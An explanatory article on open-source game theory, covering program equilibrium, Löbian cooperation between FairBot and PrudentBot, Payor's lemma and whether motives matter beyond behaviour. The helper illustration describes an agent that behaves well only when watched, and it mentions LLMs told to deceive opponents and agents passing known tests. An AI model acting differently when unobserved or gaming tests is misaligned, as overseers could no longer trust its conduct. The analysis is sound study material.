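# Strategic interaction when agents can inspect each other's reasons, not only their actions

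## What there is to inspect: actions, policies, programs and motives

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. In its standard models, each player knows the rules and the payoffs, and responds to what the other players do or to what it expects them to do. In a branch of the field that goes back to the 1980s, each player can read the other's decision procedure before choosing. A model can go further and let a player see why another acts as it does, for instance whether it helps because it wants the same result or because it wants to be thought well of. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether knowing another player's motives should change anything.

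### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the argument concerns one game, the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the usual account credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are better off if both stay silent than if both confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting.

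The payoffs can be any numbers in the right order. Those below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way, Row gets one point more by defecting, and the same holds for Column. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation.

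A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could move from −1 to 0 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switched would drop from 0 to −1. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with probability *q* loses an average of *q* points compared with always defecting, whatever the other does. The game therefore has one equilibrium, in which each player gets 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

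If both players know how many times they will play the game, they still defect in every round of every equilibrium. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of rounds is uncertain, because each player can respond to the other's past actions in later rounds. Reading the other player's procedure doesn't require past or future rounds, so it can support cooperation even between strangers who meet once.

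### Programs that read each other

The idea grew out of an older argument for cooperating. Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that two fully rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, so each is really choosing between a payoff of 2 for both and a payoff of 0 for both. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called this "clearly an unusual argument" and avoided the disputes over free will and backwards causation that surround it. He replaced the two people with computer programs that each receive the other's text as data. He took the idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had proposed studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) written on their foreheads.

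In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the term to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

Howard's program for such a game cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Comparing texts avoids the regress that traps the more obvious program, which runs the opponent's program to predict its move and then responds. When two programs of that sort meet, each runs the other running the first, and neither ever finishes. R. Preston McAfee had reached Howard's solution independently in an unpublished article of 1984, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at it again in 2004. Later writers call the program CliqueBot.

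Howard's program can recognise a copy of itself without containing its own full text, which would have to contain a further copy, and so on. Its instructions are written twice, first in the ordinary way and then inside quotation marks. The program checks whether the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks.

Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, supplied the name and the general theory. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one, given the other's. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs instead of actions. Two copies of CliqueBot satisfy the definition:

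- The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.
- Suppose one player submits something else. The texts no longer match, and the remaining CliqueBot defects.
- Against a defector the newcomer can get 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Both are worse than 2, so the change does not pay.

The argument covers every possible replacement because CliqueBot responds only to the mismatch. In the ordinary game, a player who switches to defection collects 3 because the other player still cooperates, whereas here the switch changes what the other program does.

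Howard calculated how the self-recognising program would score in a mixed population of ten players, where five always defect, five use the program, and each plays every other once. His payoffs were slightly different (3, 2, 1 and 0). A player who always defects scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A self-recogniser scores 2 against each of the four other self-recognisers and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

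Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when players can read each other's programs. If both programs defect whatever they read, neither player can change the other's action by submitting a different program. Open code adds a better equilibrium but does not determine which of the two the players will reach.

Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, program equilibria can produce every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets a minimum payoff. That minimum is the lowest payoff the others could hold the player down to by punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 0, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify, but an outcome that gives one player −1 does not.

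*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. CliqueBot meets this standard because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate back, but very few programs qualify. Howard noticed that someone could copy his program, insert a few extra spaces, and so create a separate group whose members cooperate among themselves and defect against the original, even though the difference has no bearing on how either plays the game. A program that based its choice on what its opponent will do, rather than on how the opponent's text looks, would not have this fault.

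### Four objects of inspection

CliqueBot inspects text. An inspector might look at several other things, and much of the disagreement over transparency comes from running them together.

An action is what an agent does on one occasion. In ordinary games, it is all that anyone sees of an opponent, and it reveals little. For example, someone who watched CliqueBot cooperate with a copy of itself could not distinguish it from a program that cooperates with everyone.

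A policy is what the agent would do in every case, including cases that never arise. CliqueBot's policy is to cooperate with exactly one text and defect against all others. An inspector who tests an agent learns only the part of its policy that the tests cover. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player who knows the test inputs can behave well on those and do anything on the rest.

A more general theorem covers partial transparency, where a player receives only some information about the other's program. If each player could always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent and takes whichever action the player likes, then program equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that neither player cooperates in equilibrium. A player can therefore disclose a great deal about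 its program without affecting the outcome, if none of the information rules out a change in conduct.

A program is the procedure that computes the policy. Someone who has the program can in principle work out the whole policy, but this can be hard. One example is a program that defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. If the limit on proof length is large enough, the program cooperates with a copy of itself, which logicians in this field call an instance of Löbian cooperation. Critch and colleagues showed the rule to about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty and gave them around five minutes to discuss what the program would do against its copy. About 95% guessed that it would defect.

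The same policy can also come from different programs. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if they act alike against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues' formal definition is slightly stricter, requiring that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove the agreement for each opponent. CliqueBot can treat equivalent agents differently because their texts differ. Suppose a program V has the same text as CliqueBot except for one comment line, and cooperates only when the opponent's text is exactly CliqueBot's. V and CliqueBot give the same answer to every opponent, including each other. Yet CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against V, while V cooperates with CliqueBot and gets a payoff of −1.

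A motive, or reason, is the goal or consideration that produces an action and determines what the agent would do if circumstances changed. It is different from an intention, though the two are easily confused. The philosopher David Gauthier calls a player transparent if others can see its intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect such a player to carry out a visible intention if it would gain by dropping it when the time comes. This problem doesn't arise with a program, which runs as written once the player has submitted it. Inspecting a player's motive means finding out what lies behind its intention and whether that would keep the intention in place under temptation.

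A motive also doesn't have to appear in the program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote Python programs to play repeated games for them, and each model could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next. Some models were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. These instructions affected the code. The deceptive group's programs contained the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, while the cooperative group relied on countermeasures and wrote most of the programs that directly imitated the opponent. But the models rewrote their code every round and kept the same objective throughout, so an opponent who fully understood one round's program would still have had reason to wonder about the objective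 that would shape the next.

### An illustration: two helpers

The value of knowing a motive depends on what else one knows. In an example with invented numbers, a manager has to decide whether to trust a helper with a task. Trusting yields 2 if the helper helps and −6 if the helper betrays the manager. Not trusting yields 0.

There are two types of helper. One shares the manager's goal and always helps. The other is an instrumental approval seeker, who helps because being seen to help brings a reward, and whose help stops when the reward does. This second helper betrays the manager whenever nobody is watching, which is half the time. Trusting the goal-sharer yields 2. Trusting the approval seeker yields, on average,

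½ × 2 + ½ × (−6) = −2.

Let *p* be the chance that a given helper shares the goal. If the manager cannot tell the types apart, trust yields

2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

on average, which is at least 0 only if *p* is at least one half. At exactly one half, trusting everyone and trusting no one both come to 0.

If the manager can read motives perfectly, trusting the half of helpers who share the goal yields 2 per task, and turning the other half away yields 0. The average rises from 0 to 1 per task, so the reading is worth 1 at even odds. It is worth less when the manager is already fairly sure of a helper's motive. If nine helpers in ten share the goal, trusting everyone yields 1.6 and trusting selectively yields 1.8, a gain of 0.2.

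The two types behave identically on watched tasks, so no record of such tasks could separate them. But their policies differ, and a manager who somehow knew what each helper would do unobserved could make the same decisions without considering motives. The figure of 1 also assumes that the manager has to decide before knowing whether anyone will be watching. A manager who did know could trust everyone on watched tasks and nobody on the rest, which would also bring in 1 per task if a task is equally likely to be watched or not.

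There are four competing views on whether an inspector should care about anything beyond conduct. The first is that provable behaviour is enough, because an agent that can prove what its opponent will do has no further use for the opponent's reasons. The second is that motives matter because nobody can observe or test every case, and an agent's motives predict what it will do in the rest. The third is that visible motives work as commitments, so an agent can gain from having motives that others can see and rely on, even when those motives sometimes make it act against its own interest. The fourth is that judging agents by their internals is unfair, and that a fair decision problem rewards agents equally whenever they act alike.

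## The view that provable behaviour is enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's payoff depends only on the two actions. If Row has a guarantee of what Column will do, Column's reasons for doing it don't change either player's payoffs. Likewise, if the manager has a guarantee that a particular helper will help on a particular task, trusting that helper yields 2, whether the helper shares the goal or is looking for approval.

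A mathematical proof is about as good a guarantee as anyone can have, and people can prove theorems about programs. On this view, a player reads another player's code to prove how it will behave, and can ignore anything in the code that the proof doesn't need.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues turned the idea into an agent called FairBot. It reads its opponent's code, searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if one exists. Otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because every program has a Gödel number, a claim about what a program does can be written as a claim about numbers.

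FairBot cannot be exploited as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will cooperate too. It finds such a proof easily for CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so cooperates with it, but it defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because no such proof exists.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, though this is harder to see. Each has a good reason to cooperate if the other does, but mutual defection also seems to make sense, because neither then has a proof that the other cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955.

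### Löb's theorem and the proof of cooperation

Let □φ stand for the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic:

If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a reliable system can prove this formula only when it can also prove φ itself. This may be surprising, since proving the formula for every φ, including false ones, would just amount to proving that whatever the system proves is true.

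Suppose two programmers each write a FairBot in their own way. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Peano arithmetic proves each of the following lines.

1. (□A → B) and (□B → A). This comes directly from the code. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates with it, and the reverse holds for FairBot 1.
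2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). If both proofs exist, line 1 makes both programs cooperate.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). Line 3 leads from the left side to "□A and □B", and line 2 leads from there to the right side.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form □φ → φ, with "A and B" as φ, so Löb's theorem applies.

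Since Peano arithmetic proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text. Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, whereas two CliqueBots would defect against each other. The FairBots don't need the same axioms either. Barasz and colleagues mention one FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and another that instead adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the FairBots cooperate because both systems contain the ordinary arithmetic that the argument needs.

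A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. A player that replaces its FairBot with another program can never get the payoff of 3, because the remaining FairBot does not cooperate with a program that defects against it. The most the player can get is 2, which it already had. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) emphasised that such agents cooperate in equilibrium without the prior coordination that identical programs require.

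### Why the argument is not circular

Each FairBot cooperates because of a proof that the other will. This looks like an endless regress that no finite proof could contain, in which a FairBot has to prove that its opponent proves that it proves, and so on. Most of the computer scientists who guessed wrongly about this kind of program at talks by Critch and colleagues had reasoned this way.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress with one sentence that refers to itself. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.

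- Logicians know how to build a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C", or □Ψ → C. The method is closely related to the one that lets a program refer to its own text.
- Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → C has one too, because the two are equivalent. □Ψ also has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe. Together these give a proof of C. This establishes □Ψ → □C.
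- From the programs' code, □C → C. (This is line 4 above.) Combining it with the previous step gives □Ψ → C.
- But □Ψ → C is equivalent to Ψ, so this is a proof of Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and C follows.

The argument does not require assuming that anyone cooperates. The only fact it uses about the players is the conditional □C → C, which anyone can check by reading the two programs. The proof is finite and fairly short.

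There is no matching proof of mutual defection, because FairBots act on proofs of cooperation, not proofs of defection. We can infer from a proof that FairBot 1 defects that FairBot 2 has no proof of FairBot 1's cooperation, and so defects too, only if we assume that Peano arithmetic never proves both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about itself if it is true, so the argument cannot be completed inside the system.

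### PrudentBot and the test against DefectBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake, though it may seem decent not to take advantage of a trusting opponent. They give a deliberately silly example in which someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect their friends. The virus could have mutated into something that put its host in hospital, but it hasn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the patient should spread the virus in return. Many things in the world "cooperate" in this sense without responding to what anyone else does. Someone who cared about the welfare of viruses would have different payoffs, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

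Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot cannot be exploited because it requires its opponent to cooperate with it. It also requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot, which separates opponents that cooperate conditionally from those that cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot fails this second requirement because it cooperates with DefectBot. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, using the payoffs from the previous section.

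| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the fact that DefectBot defects rules out such a proof only if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

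Once PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot's decision about FairBot depends only on whether FairBot provably cooperates with it. This gives the same pair of conditionals as line 1 of the proof above, and the rest follows as before. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both tests, it could not even cooperate with a copy of itself. Using a stronger system than PA+1 for the DefectBot test would let it cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

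Barasz and colleagues' Theorem 4.10 shows that any agent of this type that provably cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot must check how its opponent would treat a third program. Suppose instead that an agent X's choice depends only on what is provable about how its opponent treats X, and that Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot looks for exactly that proof, so it cooperates with X, and Peano arithmetic can prove this as well. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with X. X's rule therefore gives the same result for both opponents, so X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

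The theorem affects how the view should be stated. To avoid being exploited, a player needs only a guarantee about the opponent's action in the present match. To tell whether the opponent would have cooperated regardless, in which case defecting yields a higher payoff, the player also needs guarantees about parts of the opponent's policy that the present match doesn't use.

### Conduct and motives

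FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on which statements are provable about its opponent's actions, either towards the agent itself or towards certain simpler agents. By Theorem 4.8, every modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, because if two opponents provably act alike against everyone, the same statements are provable about the actions of both.

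CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its own copy and defects against V, the program that differs from it by a comment line. FairBot defects against both CliqueBot and V, since neither cooperates with it.

These agents read all of an opponent's code, but they use it only to predict conduct, not to judge motives. A proof that the opponent cooperates may rely on any part of the code, including a part that one could reasonably describe as the opponent's goal, but FairBot's choice depends only on whether a proof exists. If one program helps because it values the other player's payoff and another helps because it expects a reward, FairBot and PrudentBot treat them the same as long as the two are behaviourally equivalent. Supporters of the view count this as an advantage because it avoids the pointless defection between CliqueBots whose code differs by a few spaces.

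### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described has to search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Barasz and colleagues pointed out that one can limit the search and use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch (2016) worked out such a version in detail.

In this setting, the counterpart of FairBot is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches within the same limit for a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none.

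The limit on proof length can change the outcome, as in Critch and colleagues' example of CupodBot against DefectBot. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot has no room to write down a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and DefectBot exploits it. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot has more than enough room for the proof, so it defects.

Let *p*[*k*] be a statement that mentions the limit *k*, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most *k* characters". In the form that applies here, the limited version of Löb's theorem is that if the system proves that □ₖ*p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*] for all *k* above some number, then *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters for all large enough *k*. Now let *p*[*k*] be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its own copy. If a short enough proof of this exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's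 condition holds. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate when *k* is large enough.

The same reasoning shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. Let *p*[*k*] be the statement that CupodBot defects against its own copy. A short proof of *p*[*k*] would make it true, so by the theorem a short proof exists, and both programs defect. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, even though CupodBot looks like the kinder program because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never exploits anyone, while DupocBot looks suspicious.

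DupocBot also cooperates with many programs that are not copies of it. Roughly, it cooperates with any program that always cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. But it defects against an opponent whose code is too complex to analyse within the limit, even if that opponent would have cooperated. DupocBot therefore gives programmers a reason to write code that others can understand.

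The results don't require the programs to be perfectly predictable. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. For large *k* and *q* of at least one half, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.95.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

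Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are mirror images, but this doesn't prove that they do opposite things, because they also call on a proof checker, and swapping cooperation and defection in the programs doesn't swap them inside the checker. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by choosing a proof system that is itself symmetric.

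Their system is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, C and D, for the two actions. An axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The argument has five steps.

1. Take any proof in the system and exchange C and D throughout. Every step remains valid, and the number of symbols stays the same. A statement therefore has a proof of at most *k* symbols exactly when its mirror image has one.
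2. Exchange C and D throughout DupocBot, including in the statement that it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot.
3. If one replaces two programs with their mirror images, their searches succeed or fail as before, so each mirror image takes the opposite action to the original.
4. Suppose that DupocBot and CupodBot both cooperated. Replacing each with its mirror image gives the same match with the seats exchanged, and by step 3 both programs would now have to defect. One match cannot have two results, so they don't both cooperate. For the same reason, they don't both defect.
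5. One program therefore cooperates while the other defects. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects.

The most delicate part is naming programs inside the system so that the names change correspondingly when C and D are swapped. A plain Gödel number would stay the same, so Duclaux and colleagues built names that contain the two symbols.

With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1, whatever the value of *k*. The result also shows a weakness in relying on proof. CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither finds a proof of what the other does. Both therefore act on their defaults, and CupodBot's default leaves it with −1. An agent may be unable to prove much of what is true about its opponent, even with the opponent's complete code, so a programmer has to decide what the agent should do when it finds no proof.

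### Checking the results by computer

Duclaux and colleagues wrote all of this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which came to about 159,000 lines over some two months. The theory needs such checking because even specialists misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues described an agent that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but for large enough *k* it defects against everyone. If the agent defects, the statement it is trying to prove is true because its first half is false. A proof that the agent defects is therefore enough to make it defect, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

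The formalization covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy, and settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be, which also affects how PrudentBot behaves. When both of its tests have the same limit *k*, PrudentBot must prove in at most *k* symbols that an opponent's own search of length *k* fails against DefectBot. Such a proof always exists, because the search is finite, but it may be longer than *k*. In the unlimited case, PrudentBot can use the stronger system PA+1, but a program with a limited search has no equivalent and can only be given a larger limit. PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the proofs fit within the limit, and otherwise defects against both. It defects against CooperateBot either way.

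The position is therefore weaker for real programs than for idealised ones. A program with limited resources can provably cooperate with similar programs without being exploited, but nobody has yet shown that it can do this while also using PrudentBot's test to distinguish conditional from unconditional cooperation.

### A shorter route through Payor's lemma

Many people find the Löbian argument hard to follow even after checking each line, largely because the sentence Ψ has no obvious connection to anything the players care about. Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) presented an alternative based on a lemma by James Payor:

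If the system proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it proves *x*.

Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. In a follow-up, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch calls a group trustworthy if □*x* → *x* holds, meaning that the group will cooperate if there is a proof that it will. The condition of the lemma, which has a six-line proof, is then that the group cooperates if it is provably trustworthy.

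1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone, since a conditional holds whenever its second half does.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the condition of the lemma.
4. □*x* → *x*. Lines 2 and 3 together show that the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). Line 4 has just received a proof, so the group is provably trustworthy.
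6. *x*. By lines 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

The proof of Payor's Lemma uses no self-referential sentence. Critch counts about 18 lines for the alternative, which is to prove Löb's theorem first and then derive cooperation. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma's proof also needs only two rules about provability. The first is that if a statement has a proof, one may infer that it is provable. The second is that if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also needs the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable.

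The lemma applies to agents with a different rule from FairBot's, which is to look for a proof that its opponent cooperates. A two-player agent in Payor's style looks for a proof that if its own cooperation is provable, its opponent cooperates. In the discussion under Critch's post, Payor explained the idea as a way of breaking the loop. The agent assumes that whenever its opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes, and examines what the opponent would do in that case. Payor preferred this to the Löbian proof because it more closely resembles an agent seeing that mutual cooperation is possible and choosing it.

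The same discussion contains a proof that the Payor-style agent cooperates exactly when its opponent provably cooperates. This is FairBot's rule, so the agent is unexploitable for the same reason. The two ways of reasoning seem quite different, but because they produce the same rule, the choice between them is a matter of convenience for someone who thinks that provable behaviour is enough.

### Simulation instead of proof

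An agent could also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's program, but two agents that both did this would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates without looking at its opponent with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

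When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance *ε* of being the last. The chain ends after 1/*ε* levels on average, or 20 levels if *ε* is 0.05. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

To see whether a player could do better with another program, suppose that the replacement cooperates with probability *c*, independently in the simulation and in the real match. The simulator then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*c*. In the payoffs used here, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself, so the replacement earns

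3[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*c*] − *c* = 3*ε* + (2 − 3*ε*)*c*

on average. As long as *ε* is below two thirds, this is highest when *c* is 1, where it equals 2. Always cooperating is the best that the other player can do, and a copy of the simulator does just that. Unlike FairBot, though, the simulator is slightly exploitable, since DefectBot catches it cooperating with probability *ε*. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2025) went on to study which equilibria simulating programs can reach in general.

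Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as two forms of the same thing, since a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. Simulation fits the view that provable behaviour is enough at least as well as proof does, because the simulator sees only what its opponent does when run and does not need to know how the opponent arrives at that behaviour.

### Is any of this practical?

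The usual objection to Löbian agents is that nobody could run one, and Oesterheld argued that simulation takes much less computing than proof. DupocBot, as Critch and colleagues wrote it, checks every possible string of characters in alphabetical order to see whether it is a proof, which takes exponentially more time as the proof gets longer. Barasz and colleagues admitted that their own agents might need intractably long computations and that the perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial.

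Critch and colleagues reply that none of the theorems depends on the order of the search. If the programmers have the search try the known proof of cooperation first, two DupocBots find it in a fraction of a second. More generally, a program could first try the statements that would cut short a regress, which could make it faster than mutual simulation. However, the more the two programs are allowed to differ, the less likely it is that a ready-made proof will fit.

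The reply works for programs designed to inspect each other. It is less convincing for an agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent and must find the proof itself. Duclaux and colleagues, for example, considered it impractical to run their programs' searches, so they proved from outside how the searches would end. However, AI agents wrote most of those proofs, which suggests that finding them is no longer the main obstacle. Proving how a large neural network will behave is harder than doing so for a program a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues list this gap among the remaining problems.

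Critch and colleagues also think institutions could use the argument. Two companies could inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and then sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. If each company's policy is to cooperate once it has good evidence that the other will, the document makes its own prediction come true. Unlike a contract, the document would add no means of enforcement.

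Critch has suggested that individual people sometimes reason in a similar way. A group of friends may sense that they all expect to do something together, and this expectation makes each of them willing to join in, so it turns out to be correct. Critch bases this on introspection, not psychological studies, and also notes that Löb's theorem isn't a theorem about people, who can meet its conditions and still fail to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues are more doubtful, and think people's ability to read one another only very slightly resembles an exchange of source code.

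## The view that motives predict what actions hide

An agent that cannot prove what another will do has to predict it, and past actions cover only situations that have already come up. People who pay attention to motives hope to predict behaviour in new situations too. The biologist Robert Trivers made this argument in 1971, using the case of a cheat who makes amends. If the cheat compensates the victim out of calculation rather than guilt, the same calculation may favour cheating again once circumstances change, such as when nobody is likely to find out. The victim gets the same compensation either way, but has less reason to trust the calculating cheat in future.

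Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) modeled this intuition mathematically in *Cooperate without looking*. In their example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses us, while one who first asks how many pages it has makes us wary, even if both do the work.

### The envelope game

Two players meet repeatedly. Each round has four steps.

1. Player 1 receives a sealed envelope that states how much she would gain by defecting this time. The temptation is low with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and otherwise high.
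2. Player 1 decides whether to look inside.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both choices, ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

When player 1 cooperates, she gets *a* and player 2 gets *b*, both positive. When she defects, player 2 gets a negative payoff *d*, and player 1 gets *c*ₗ if the temptation is low and *c*ₕ if it is high, where *c*ₕ > *c*ₗ > *a*. Betrayal must also be harmful enough that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0, so player 2 would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

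If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 always continues, the relationship lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average and is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) to player 1. Hoffman and colleagues found three equilibria:

- Player 1 cooperates without looking, and player 2 ends the relationship if she looks. This requires *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.
- Player 1 looks but cooperates anyway, and player 2 ends the relationship if she defects. This requires *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ.
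- Player 1 always defects and player 2 always ends the relationship. This is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs.

If player 2 ends the relationship whenever player 1 looks, the relationship has to be worth more to player 1 than the average temptation for cooperation to last. Once she looks, she has lost the relationship's future value and may as well defect whatever the envelope contains, so she can expect to gain only the average temptation. If player 2 ignores looking, the relationship has to be worth more than the largest temptation, because player 1 can open every envelope, cooperate while the temptation is low, and defect when it is high.

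The table uses invented numbers: *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c*ₗ = 2, *c*ₕ = 10, *d* = −6, *p* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.8. Each cell gives player 1's average total payoff first, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 ends if player 1 looks | Player 2 ends if player 1 defects | Player 2 always ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Look, cooperate anyway | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Look, cooperate only if temptation is low | 2.8, −0.4 | 7.8, −1.1 | 2.8, −0.4 |
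| Always defect | 3.6, −6 | 3.6, −6 | 3.6, −6 |

The relationship is worth 5 to player 1, which is more than the average temptation of 3.6 but less than the high temptation of 10. If player 2 ends the relationship whenever player 1 looks at the temptation, her best strategy is to cooperate without looking, and both get 5. If he responds only to defections, she does best by looking and cooperating only when the temptation is low. She then gets 7.8 and he loses 1.1. With these payoffs, player 2 can sustain cooperation only if he responds to how player 1 decides as well as to what she does.

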